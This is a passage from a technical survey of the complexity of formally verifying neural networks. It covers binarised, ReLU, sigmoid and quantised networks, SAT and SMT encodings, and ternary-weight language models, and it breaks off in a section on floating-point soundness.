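The network outputs 1 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, and the network's size is proportional to the formula's length. Each OR neuron gives weight 0 to variables outside its clause, so the construction requires weights of 0 as well as 1 and −1.

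### Covering part of an image

Goyal and Dutta also study occlusion, in which a rectangular window covers part of an image. They ask whether some choice of the window's position and content changes the label.

If every covered pixel may have its own brightness, the problem is NP-complete. To translate a formula, let the window cover the whole image, and let the first layer turn each pixel into 1 or −1 depending on whether its brightness is at least 127.5. Choosing the brightnesses then amounts to choosing a truth assignment, and the rest of the network evaluates the formula.

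If all covered pixels must have the same colour c, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For a fixed window position, the sum in each first-layer neuron has the form m × c + q, where m and q are constants. This sum changes sign at most once, at c = −q/m, so a first layer with N neurons has at most N such breakpoints. Between neighbouring breakpoints, the outputs of the first layer and all later layers stay the same, so it is enough to test a limited number of colours.

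In Goyal and Dutta's example, an image has six pixels with values 2, 3, 13, 14, 15 and 16, and the window covers the last four. The two first-layer sums are 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, so the breakpoints are −1 and −1.5. Working through the remaining layers gives these predictions:

| Colour | First-layer outputs | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| c < −1.5 | −1, −1 | 3 |
| −1.5 ≤ c < −1 | −1, 1 | 1 |
| c ≥ −1 | 1, 1 | 3 |

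The original image belongs to class 3, so only a narrow band of colours changes the label. (The preprint's own table contains arithmetic errors and shows different scores.)

The published algorithm tests each breakpoint and one colour below the smallest. This can miss a counterexample if a neuron's sum falls as c rises. For example, a neuron that computes sign(−c) is on for c ≤ 0 and off above 0, but the algorithm would test only 0 and −0.1. Testing one more colour between each pair of neighbouring breakpoints, and one above the largest, fixes this and brings the total to at most 2N + 1 colours per position. A 10 × 10 window has 361 positions in a 28 × 28 image, so a network with 200 first-layer neurons needs at most about 145,000 runs.

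### Why ReLU queries are in NP

To show that ReLU queries are in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself as the short witness. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument, because a counterexample consists of real numbers and the original proof does not show that any counterexample has a short enough description.

Sälzer and Lange instead use the phases as the witness, with one bit per ReLU. Once every phase is fixed, the query is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. This also fills the original gap, because if a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose length in digits is polynomial in the length of the program. Every satisfiable query therefore has a counterexample of polynomial length.

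The same proof works for any activation made of finitely many linear pieces. It also shows that verification takes polynomial time for any fixed limit on the number of ReLUs. For example, a network with ten ReLUs needs at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs it has.

### From 3-SAT to a ReLU network

3-SAT is SAT restricted to clauses with three literals, and it is still NP-complete. Katz and colleagues translate it into a ReLU query by writing "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. The negation of x is then 1 − x, and a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

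y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If all three literals are 0, y is 0. If one or more are 1, y is 1, because the ReLU removes any excess. The output neuron adds up the values for all n clauses, and the query is whether the total can equal n.

This would be enough if the inputs could only be 0 or 1, but they can also be fractions. Consider the formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

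No true/false assignment satisfies the formula, but when x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the literals in every clause add up to 1, so all four clauses would evaluate to true in the network.

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions with an extra part of the network for each input, which computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that this kept x within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that x = 2ε gives 0 and so passes the test. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. Their replacement is

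ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. With this change the translation works, so the claim of NP-completeness was right although the original proof was not.

### How simple can a hard network be?

One hidden layer is enough for NP-hardness. Sälzer and Lange combine the parts above into a single sum. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the output is

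y = Σ (ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2)) − Σ ReLU(1 − cⱼ)

where cⱼ is the sum of the literals in clause j and every input lies between 0 and 1. The query asks whether y can equal n/2. A variable contributes 1/2 if it is 0 or 1, and less otherwise. Each false clause subtracts something. The output therefore reaches n/2 only when all inputs are 0 or 1 and every clause is true. At the misleading point x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the first sum is 0, so the output falls short.

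Using a deeper network, Sälzer and Lange prove that verification remains NP-hard even when all weights and biases are limited to 0, one negative number and one positive number. Weights of −1, 0 and 1 are a special case, so ternary weights alone do not make a ReLU network easier to verify in the worst case.

Nor does a single input. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification is NP-hard for networks with one input and one output. This may seem surprising, since a single hidden layer of 40 ReLUs divides the line into at most 41 pieces. Depth makes the difference. Consider the function

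t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

The tent map rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Applying it twice gives two such peaks, and each further application doubles their number. Twenty applications use only 40 ReLUs but produce 1,048,576 linear pieces. Each piece corresponds to a different sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices, so a single real input can take the place of 20 Boolean variables. The breakpoint argument for single-colour occlusion therefore does not carry over to deep ReLU networks, because it relies on the later layers adding no breakpoints, as in a binarised network.

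### Could a SAT solver do it all?

Since the ReLU problem is in NP and SAT is NP-complete, every ReLU query can be translated in polynomial time into a propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly when the query is, even though the network's inputs are real numbers. The reason to use linear real arithmetic is therefore efficiency.

Such a formula would describe a program that checks a witness. It would have Boolean variables for the phases and for every digit of a possible counterexample, and clauses that encode the arithmetic. The number of digits is polynomial but can still be large. Suppose each value in an ACAS Xu network needs 1,000 bits and each weight 32. A multiplication then takes about 32,000 one-bit additions, so the network's 13,000 weights require over 400 million additions, each of which needs several clauses.

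With simplex, a solver can record a contradiction between two bounds as a single theory lemma, whereas a SAT solver would have to derive it from clauses about individual digits.

### Feedback loops and universal triggers

These results concern a single pass through the network. A controller runs many times, and each decision affects its next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer that feed their output back in as input. The task is to approximate the worst output within T rounds.

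The difficulty depends on how the query specifies T, the number of rounds. If the query's length grows in proportion to T, as when T is written as one mark per round, the task is NP-hard. If T is written in binary, where 20 digits can specify a million rounds, the task is hard for NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. With no limit on the number of rounds, the task is undecidable, because a small network in a loop can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever reach a given state.

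Some security questions are harder even for a single pass. An ordinary query tests whether a bad input exists, while a universal-trigger query tests whether one small pattern misleads the network on *every* permitted input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives complexity-theoretic reasons why a bounded number of ordinary queries cannot replace the search over possible triggers.

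### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid of x is exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1), and tanh has a similar formula, so exact queries about these functions need a logic of real numbers with the exponential function. The theory of addition, multiplication and order on the real numbers is decidable, even for statements with "for every" and "there exists". Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether it remains decidable when the exponential function is added, and this question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, is still open.

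The difficulty is testing exact equality. Suppose a query depends on whether an expression with exponentials equals zero. A program can calculate more and more digits, and a non-zero digit will eventually appear if the value is not zero. But no finite number of zeros proves that the value is zero, so in that case the program never reaches a point where it can stop with an answer.

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) consider networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a less common activation that computes ln(max(0, x) + 1). They prove that verification of these networks is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is decidable. Whether that theory is decidable is known as Tarski's problem.

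One direction is a simple rewriting. If a program could decide the theory, it could also verify the networks, because y = sigmoid(x) means the same as

(exp(x) + 1) × y = exp(x)

and similar equations describe tanh and NLReLU.

The converse takes more work, since a verification query can multiply variables only by constants. Isac and colleagues first recover the logarithm from the activations. For x between 0 and 1,

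ln(x) = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)

At x = 0.5, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to −0.693, or ln(0.5). A query can express the inverse functions with the constraints sigmoid(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. It can then use logarithms to express multiplication, because for positive numbers w = u × v exactly when ln(w) = ln(u) + ln(v).

The remaining obstacle is that a verification query is only about whether suitable values exist, while Tarski's problem also includes statements that mix "for every" with "there exists". Isac and colleagues overcome this with a result by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie, which lets them replace the exponential function with exp(1/(1 + x²)). A program can rewrite any statement about this function as a pure existence statement.

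This half of the proof needs NLReLU. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, Isac and colleagues prove only that verification is decidable if Tarski's theory is. Someone might therefore find an exact algorithm for these networks without solving Tarski's problem. According to earlier work they cite, such an algorithm already exists for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

Macintyre and Wilkie also proved, in 1996, that Tarski's theory of real arithmetic with exponentiation is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, this conjecture from number theory says that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations beyond those that follow from the rules of exponentiation. If the conjecture is true, every exact equality has an algebraic reason that a program can search for. Mathematicians widely believe the conjecture but are far from proving it. It would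 imply, for example, that e + π is irrational, which nobody has proved.

The precise complexity of exact verification with smooth activations is also open. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the problem as at least as hard as the ReLU case and its classification as an active research topic.

### Answers with a tolerance

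Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoid the problem of exact equality by accepting a weaker answer. The user chooses a small positive number δ. The solver then relaxes every condition by δ, so that f(x) ≥ 0 becomes f(x) ≥ −δ, and gives one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original query has no solution.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that the relaxed query has a solution.

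Both statements can be true at once, and the solver may then give either answer, so it never has to decide whether a value is exactly zero. If all variables have bounded ranges, this makes the problem decidable for a wide class of functions, including the exponential function.

For example, suppose the query is whether sigmoid(x) can reach 0.7311 when x is between 0 and 1. The largest value of sigmoid(x) on that interval is about 0.73106, so the exact answer is no. With δ = 0.001, the relaxed query requires only 0.7301, which x = 1 achieves, so the solver may return "δ-satisfiable". With δ = 0.00001, the relaxed query requires 0.73109, which is still out of reach, so the solver must return "unsatisfiable".

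An "unsatisfiable" answer thus proves the property. A "δ-satisfiable" answer means that the property either fails or holds by too small a margin. The user can run the network on the returned input to check whether it is a real counterexample. If it isn't, a smaller δ may settle the question, but this doesn't always work. For example, sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x) always equals 1, so it never exceeds 1. But it exceeds 1 − δ for every positive δ, so the solver may return "δ-satisfiable" however small δ is.

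If the formula has a separate equation for each neuron, each equation may be off by δ. Later layers can magnify these errors, so the tolerance on the network's output may be much larger than δ.

Tolerance makes the problem decidable, but it does not make it easy. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that asking for a network's largest output up to a given error is NP-complete for activations with limited slope, which include ReLU and sigmoid. They also show how to reduce other queries to this form by adding neurons. For instance, y₁ and y₂ are both at least 0 exactly when

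−ReLU(−y₁) − ReLU(−y₂) ≥ 0

*Iterated Narrow Networks* extends its hardness results to all common smooth activations, with six neurons per layer instead of four, and finds that the problems remain hard when a tolerance is allowed.

### Quantised networks

A quantised network computes with fixed-width numbers, often 8 bits, so it has finitely many possible inputs and verification is decidable. The complexity of verification has caused some confusion.

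Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard when the property is a bit-vector formula. Such a formula can refer to individual bits and combine numbers with bit-wise "and", "or" and "not". PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

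The proof translates Boolean formulas with "for every" and "there exists" into network queries. Take the statement that for every u₁ and u₂ there is an x that is true exactly when u₁ and u₂ differ. There are four combinations of u₁ and u₂, so a four-bit number can hold all the values at once:

| Variable | Value in each combination |
|---|---|
| u₁ | 0011 |
| u₂ | 0101 |
| x | 0110 |

One bit-wise calculation on these numbers checks all four combinations. With k variables under "for every", each number needs 2ᵏ bits. For k = 30, that is over a billion bits, or 134 megabytes. But the query only has to include the width, 2³⁰, which takes 31 binary digits to write down.

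The usual argument for membership in NP fails here because a counterexample may be exponentially longer than the query, and even one run of the network could take exponential time. Without the network, bit-vector formulas of this kind are in NP despite their huge widths, so Henzinger and colleagues conclude that the extra difficulty comes from the quantised network. A likely reason is that bit-wise operations treat each bit position separately, while the network's arithmetic carries information from one position to another.

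Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) dispute this reading in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, arguing that the increase comes from the richer specification language, not from quantisation. However, they prove that with fixed precision the problem is NP-complete for both linear conditions and bit-vector formulas, so neither a bit-vector specification nor quantisation is enough to take it outside NP. The hardness proof depends on combining both with an enormous width written in compact notation.

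Whether such a width is realistic depends on the situation. Alsmann and colleagues give the example of someone who imports a trained network with the instruction to run it at a stated width, so the query contains the width as an ordinary number. For a network already installed on a device, the width is the size of the processor's registers, and it makes more sense to count every bit. Verifying an 8-bit network on real hardware is in NP.

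Henzinger and colleagues proved only that the problem is at least as hard as anything in PSPACE, so it might be harder. Alsmann and colleagues add upper bounds for networks whose width is a separate part of the query. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* credits them with proving PSPACE-completeness, which would mean the upper and lower bounds match, but they do not claim completeness in their own abstract.

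### Why these classes do not predict solving times

A complexity class describes only the hardest queries. The hardness proofs use networks built to encode SAT formulas, and nothing in ordinary training favours such networks.

The number of ReLUs whose phase is still undecided is often a better guide to how hard a problem is than its complexity class. Widening the input box can leave many more phases undecided without changing the network or the complexity class.

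Problems in the same complexity class can also differ greatly in how hard they are to solve in practice. Verification is NP-complete for both ReLU networks and quantised networks of fixed precision, yet Henzinger and colleagues report that tools for quantised networks could handle only much smaller networks than tools for ReLU networks could. Jia and Rinard found that solving time depended heavily on how the network was trained, even for a single binarised architecture.

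According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), exact verification can remain hard after a small random change to a network's weights, so hard networks are not just rare accidents. The simplex method behaves differently. It can take exponentially many steps, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that slight random noise in the constraints makes the expected number polynomial. If trained networks are easier to verify than the worst case, the explanation must involve more than the absence of finely tuned weights.

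### Complexity by type of network

This table gives the complexity of deciding whether a counterexample exists. Where this is NP-complete, deciding whether the property holds is coNP-complete, which means that there is always a short proof when the property fails, but there may not be one when it holds.

| Network and query | Logic | Decidable? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised | Propositional | Yes | NP-complete |
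| Binarised, single-colour occlusion | Propositional | Yes | Polynomial time |
| ReLU, rational weights | Linear real arithmetic | Yes | NP-complete |
| ReLU, fixed limit on the number of ReLUs | Linear real arithmetic | Yes | Polynomial time |
| ReLU in a loop, unlimited rounds | Linear real arithmetic for each round | No | – |
| ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, exact | Real arithmetic with exp | Open; yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true | At least NP-hard |
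| ReLU and sigmoid, largest output up to a given error | Real arithmetic with exp, with tolerance | Yes | NP-complete |
| Quantised, fixed precision | Bit-vectors | Yes | NP-complete |
| Quantised, bit-vector property, width in binary notation | Bit-vectors | Yes | PSPACE-hard |

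## What about networks between one bit and real numbers?

Computers store numbers in finitely many bits, so a SAT solver could in principle verify any deployed network without linear real arithmetic. This would require bit-blasting, which gives each bit of each number its own Boolean variable and encodes every arithmetic operation as clauses. Bit-blasting is a practical way to get exact answers for networks with only a few bits per number, but the computation required rises quickly with the number of bits.

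### What one operation costs

In a binarised network, multiplying an input by its weight takes no clauses, because the product is just a literal or its negation.

For longer numbers, the encoder uses the same kind of circuits as a processor. A full adder takes two bits and a carry and outputs a sum bit and a new carry. The sum bit needs 8 clauses and the carry needs 6, so adding two n-bit numbers takes 14n clauses. To multiply two numbers, the circuit makes one shifted copy of the first number for each bit of the second, and adds the copies whose bit is 1. Brain (2021), in *Further Steps Down The Wrong Path*, counts 3n² clauses for selecting the copies and 14n(n − 1) for adding them, which is 976 clauses for 8-bit numbers. Kroening and Strichman (2016), in *Bit Vectors*, give a similar figure of 1,001 for 8 bits, and 17,057 for 32 bits.

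Adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers is also expensive, because the circuit must line up their exponents first. A rough count, using Brain's figures for the individual operations, is:

| Step | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Compare the two magnitudes | 186 |
| Swap the numbers if the second is larger | 256 |
| Subtract the exponents | 112 |
| Shift the smaller number's digits to the right | 540 |
| Add or subtract the digits | 486 |
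| Shift the result back to standard form | 540 |
| Adjust the exponent | 112 |
| Round | 168 |
| Total | 2,400 |

This leaves out the circuit that counts leading zeros and the special cases for infinities and very small numbers, so a complete encoding would be longer.

The figure of 976 clauses applies when both factors are unknown. A trained network has fixed weights, and multiplying by a constant takes fewer clauses. Shifting by a fixed distance only renames variables, so multiplying by 64 adds no clauses. Multiplying by 127 would take six additions by the ordinary method, but 127x = 128x − x, so one subtraction is enough. Multiplying by 85 takes two additions, because 5x = 4x + x and 85x = 16 × 5x + 5x.

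Most of the clauses then come from adding up the products. A neuron with 784 inputs and 8-bit numbers needs a 26-bit sum to avoid overflow. Each addition takes 364 clauses, so the 783 additions take about 285,000. A binarised neuron of the same size needs about 11,000 clauses with a binary counter. With floating-point numbers, the additions alone would take about 1.9 million clauses.

The number of clauses is only a rough guide to solving time. Brain calls size the easiest measure to obtain and the least predictive of performance, and *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2017) does not treat the growth of multiplier formulas as a significant problem in itself. Solving time also depends on how much unit propagation can deduce when only some bits are known. For a single addition, propagation finds every bit that follows from the known ones. Multiplication probably has no small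 encoding with this property, because such an encoding would make it fast to factor large numbers. Someone could set the result to a product of two primes and use propagation to work out the bits of one prime, one after another.

Fixed weights avoid this difficulty, but addition causes another. For example, x + y can never exceed x + y + 1 if there are enough bits to avoid overflow. Simplex shows this with one subtraction, while a SAT solver has to track the carries in two separate adders.

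### Encoding a quantised network

A quantised network computes with short whole numbers that stand for fractions. With two fractional bits, for example, the program stores 0.75 as 3 and 1.25 as 5. Their product is 15, which has four fractional bits. Shifting it right by two places gives 3, which stands for 0.75, although the exact product is 0.9375. A neuron adds all its products before this shift. It then adds the bias and clamps the result between 0 and a fixed maximum.

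SMT solvers handle such calculations with the theory of bit-vectors. Its variables are fixed-width numbers, and its operations include addition, shifting and comparison as a processor performs them. Many solvers first simplify the formula and then bit-blast what remains into propositional logic.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), presented what they describe as the first complete verification method for quantised networks. They encode the sum, the shift and the clamp exactly. (They describe the shift as rounding towards zero, but the arithmetic shift in their formula rounds negative numbers down, so −15 becomes −4 instead of −3. The encoding has to match whatever the hardware does.)

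Giacobbe and colleagues found that the order of the additions matters greatly. A processor adds the products one at a time, which for 784 inputs creates a chain of 783 additions. They instead split the sum into two halves, split each half again, and so on. The result is the same because nothing overflows, but each product now passes through at most ten additions.

Their network recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. They trained it with floating-point numbers and then converted it to versions with 6 to 10 bits. On the 6-bit version, the solver Boolector had a median time of 3 hours 25 minutes per query with the chain and 18 minutes with the balanced sum. With 7 or more bits, the chain always exceeded the limit of 16 hours, while the balanced version took these times:

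| Bits | Median solving time | Accuracy | Correct and robust | Robust over the reals but not when quantised | Robust when quantised but not over the reals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

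The percentages cover the 244 of 300 images for which every method finished in time. Z3, CVC4 and Yices could not handle even the 6-bit version. Boolector also verified a 6-bit convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, but failed on the same network with 7 bits.

### More bits do not always mean more robustness

The share of the images that are robust never falls as the number of bits rises, but an individual image can lose robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues found some images that were robust in the 7-bit network but had counterexamples in the 9-bit and 10-bit networks. Others had counterexamples in the 7-bit network but none in the 8-bit one.

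Rounding a single number shows how this can happen. Rounded to the nearest value, with ties rounded up, 5/16 becomes 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. A network that chooses class 1 whenever this number is at least 0.3 therefore does so with one or three bits, but not with two. Truncating a single positive number can't have this effect, because extra bits never lower the result. But a network truncates at every layer, and a negative weight reverses the direction of an error. Giacobbe and colleagues constructed a network with four hidden neurons that is robust around one input with one or three fractional bits but has a counterexample with two.

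A proof for one bit width therefore doesn't guarantee the same result at another, and neither does a proof over the real numbers. At 6 bits, a quarter of the images had no counterexample over the reals but did have one in the quantised network. The 6-bit network probably misclassifies most of these images even when they are unchanged, since its accuracy is only 73.4%. At 10 bits, the two results differed for 0.8% of the images.

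The number of bits also affected a fairness property. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, which range from 0 to 100, and calculated how much the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. The smallest bound they could prove was 15 points with 10 bits and 22 points with 6 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

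### Simplifying the formula first

Boolector took 18 minutes per query even for the 6-bit network. Henzinger and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, made the encoding much faster. They first calculate a range for every neuron, working forward from the permitted inputs, then use these ranges in two ways.

One is to remove unnecessary cases from the clamp. Suppose the clamp limits a value to between 0 and 63. If the sum always lies between 5 and 40, the clamp has no effect and the encoder can leave it out. If the sum lies between −9 and 40, the encoder needs only the lower limit. This resembles a ReLU whose phase is already known.

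The other is to use fewer bits for each sum. Without the ranges, a 6-bit neuron with 784 inputs needs 23 bits to rule out overflow. If its sum always lies between −20 and 100, 8 bits are enough.

A third technique shares multiplications between neurons that read the same input. For example, if one neuron needs 3x and another needs 6x, the encoder can obtain 6x by shifting 3x one place.

Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit network with the same layer sizes as before. The table shows how many of the roughly 100 digit images in each row the solver finished. Boolector passes the bit-blasted formula to a separate SAT solver, here Lingeling or CaDiCaL.

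| ε | Earlier encoding, Lingeling | Earlier encoding, CaDiCaL | Improved encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The median time for solved queries fell from 8,803 seconds with Lingeling to 2,798 with CaDiCaL, and then to 5 with the improved encoding. Henzinger and colleagues report a speed-up of more than a thousand times. With CaDiCaL as the solver for both encodings, the medians differ by a factor of about 560. This probably understates the gain, because the improved encoding's median includes many harder queries that the earlier encoding never finished.

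Nearly all of the gain came from simplifying the clamps. The solver finished 318 queries with all techniques, 316 without shared multiplications, 315 without reduced widths, and only 88 without simplified clamps. Reducing the widths raised the total time from 5.1 to 7.9 hours. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the extra links between variables hinder the quick search that Boolector tries before bit-blasting.

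*Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes a related encoding for Bitwuzla, another bit-vector solver. Negative numbers slowed this solver considerably, so the encoding adds the terms with positive weights and those with negative weights separately, then subtracts once.

*QVIP* (2022) applies integer programming to quantised networks, as an alternative to encoding them in bits. Rounding is easy to express with whole-number variables. For example, y is s/4 rounded down exactly when 4y ≤ s ≤ 4y + 3.

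### One variable per threshold

*Formal verification for quantized neural networks* (Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó, 2023) shows how the counting method for binarised neurons can also handle activations with several levels, if the weights are −1, 0 or 1. For example, if an activation can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, the network rounds each value to the nearest level, so the boundaries between levels are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The encoding uses one Boolean variable per boundary, which is true if the value reaches it. The activation equals −1 plus 0.5 for each true variable, so an activation of 0.5 has its first three variables true and the fourth false.

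Consider a neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ and rounds the result to one of the five levels. Let s₁ and s₂ be the numbers of true variables for the two inputs. Then

x₁ − x₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/2

As in a binarised neuron, the encoder negates the literals of the input with weight −1. The number of true literals, out of eight, is then s₁ + (4 − s₂). The neuron's four output variables are true when this number is at least 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively. For example, if x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, then s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 2, so five literals are true. The first three output variables are therefore true, and the output is 0.5, which equals x₁ − x₂.

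Each neuron becomes four reified cardinality constraints over the same literals, which any solver for binarised networks can handle. The method suits only numbers with very few bits, because the number of variables per activation grows with the number of levels. An 8-bit activation has 256 levels and needs 255 variables. A neuron with 784 such inputs would need 255 constraints, each over about 200,000 literals.

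Kovásznai and colleagues tested a network with five levels and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, which classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly. They used 20 images and allowed changes of up to 1, 3 or 5 per pixel. MiniCARD, a SAT solver with built-in counting, solved all but one of the queries within 20 minutes. Every solved query produced a counterexample, so the experiment does not show how long a proof would take. It also does not support their hope that extra levels make a network more robust.

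### When real numbers reach a sign function

Some networks are only partly binarised. XNOR-Net, an image-recognition design, for example, combines binarised layers with ordinary ones. Other networks have binary activations throughout but take real-valued inputs directly.

Each neuron in the first layer then divides the input space with a flat boundary. The boundary is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two and a plane if there are three. Take two neurons that read the same input x, which lies between −1 and 1:

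- h₁ is on when 3x + 1 ≥ 0, so when x ≥ −1/3
- h₂ is on when −4x + 2 ≥ 0, so when x ≤ 1/2

At least one of h₁ and h₂ is always on, since no x is both below −1/3 and above 1/2. In DPLL(T), the theory solver detects this and returns the clause (h₁ ∨ h₂), which a purely propositional encoding would lack. If all later layers are binarised, they need no further arithmetic.

With more inputs, linear arithmetic still determines which patterns of signs can occur, as it does for the phases of ReLUs.

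An input with many levels still has finitely many possible values, unlike a real input. Kim and Luedtke, for example, allow each pixel to be any multiple of 1/q between 0 and 1. Their integer program represents each pixel as a whole number from 0 to q, so it doesn't need to split the pixel into bits.

Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, added the sign function to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. The solver treats a sign function with input b and output f much as it treats a ReLU. It repairs a mismatch by setting f to the sign of b and, if repairs are not enough, splits the query into two cases:

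- b ≥ 0 and f = 1
- b < 0 and f = −1

Simplex works with bounds that include their endpoint, so the solver replaces b < 0 with b ≤ −ε for a very small ε. This skips inputs where b lies between −ε and 0, so the method is sound only if ε is small enough.

Marabou also needs linear bounds for signs that it has not yet fixed. If b lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

2b/u − 1 ≤ f ≤ 1 − 2b/l

In the paper's example, the two neurons above have outputs f₁ and f₂, each −1 or 1, and the goal is to find the lowest possible value of f₁ + f₂. Considering the neurons separately gives a lower limit of −2, and the linear bounds raise it to −8/9. Since the sum can only be −2, 0 or 2, this proves that it is at least 0 without a case split.

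Amir and colleagues first tested a network for handwritten digits with six binarised blocks. They call it strictly binarised, but they removed the sign function from its first block to improve accuracy, so the first signs apply to sums of real numbers. Marabou solved 458 of 500 robustness queries within 5,000 seconds each on eight processor cores. The choice of which sign to split was especially important. Among the first five undecided signs, the solver splits the one whose range is most evenly balanced around zero. Splitting a range from −10 to 10 gives two cases of similar size, while splitting a range from −10 to 1 gives one large and one small. When Marabou divided the input ranges instead, it solved only 218 queries.

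The second test used a very small XNOR-Net that classified pictures of clothing with 71% accuracy. Its two convolutional layers had three and two filters respectively. Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries, each within two hours. It proved 138 properties, averaging 9 seconds each, and found 65 counterexamples, averaging 22 minutes each. According to Amir and colleagues, this was the first formal verification of a network with both binarised and other layers.

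### Language models with ternary weights

Since 2023, researchers have trained language models they describe as "1-bit". *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents BitNet b1.58, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose name refers to the base-2 logarithm of 3, about 1.58. Its version with 3 billion parameters performed about as well as a comparable model with 16-bit numbers and used 3.55 times less memory. Binarised networks with sparse weights use the same three values, so their SAT encoding may seem to work here too.

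Only the weights in BitNet b1.58 are ternary. The activations have 8 bits, so a neuron adds and subtracts 8-bit numbers, and the result depends on their sizes as well as their signs. The method of Kovásznai and colleagues could count such values, but it would need about 255 variables for each one. If the additions were bit-blasted instead, with 20 bits for each, a neuron with 4,096 non-zero weights would need about 1.1 million clauses, and a layer of 4,096 such neurons would need nearly 5 billion.

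Normalisation is a further obstacle. In a binarised network, the normalisation constants are fixed after training, so they can become part of the neuron's threshold. BitNet b1.58 instead calculates its scaling factors from the activations for each token, the unit of text that a language model processes. Suppose a token has only two activations, 3 and 4. Scaling the larger one to 127 and rounding turns them into 95 and 127. If the second activation is 40 instead of 4, the 3 becomes 10 instead of 95. The encoding must therefore describe division by a quantity that depends on the input. The model also uses RMSNorm, which divides the activations by the square root of their mean square. Both divisions can change the 8-bit activations, whereas they would not change the output of a sign function, because dividing by a positive number does not change a sign.

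Other parts of the model multiply two computed values, rather than a computed value and a fixed weight. These include the SwiGLU activation function, which also contains a sigmoid, and attention, which combines information from different tokens. *LLMPi* (2025) notes that ternary weights reduce most matrix products to additions, but that attention must stay at higher precision to preserve performance.

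Later models use fewer bits for some activations. According to *BitROM* (2025), the variant BitNet a4.8 mixes 4-bit and 8-bit activations. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites more ternary models from 2025 and 2026 and a method that combines ternary weights with low-bit activations. A 4-bit activation would need only 15 threshold variables, so counting would take much less computation. The encoding would still have to describe attention and the scaling of each token.

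## Does a proof over the real numbers hold for the program that runs?

Rounding can undermine a proof about a ReLU network in two ways. Most solvers round numbers during the search, so they may miss a counterexample that exists over the real numbers. An exact solver would avoid these errors, but its proof would still be about a network that computes with real numbers, while the program that runs uses floating point and rounds after almost every operation.

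### Why the order of a sum matters

A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but not 2⁵³ + 1. The next available number is 2⁵³ + 2, and under the usual rounding rule 2⁵³ + 1 becomes 2⁵³. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show the effect with a sum of three terms:

| Order | After the first step | Result |
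|---|---|---|
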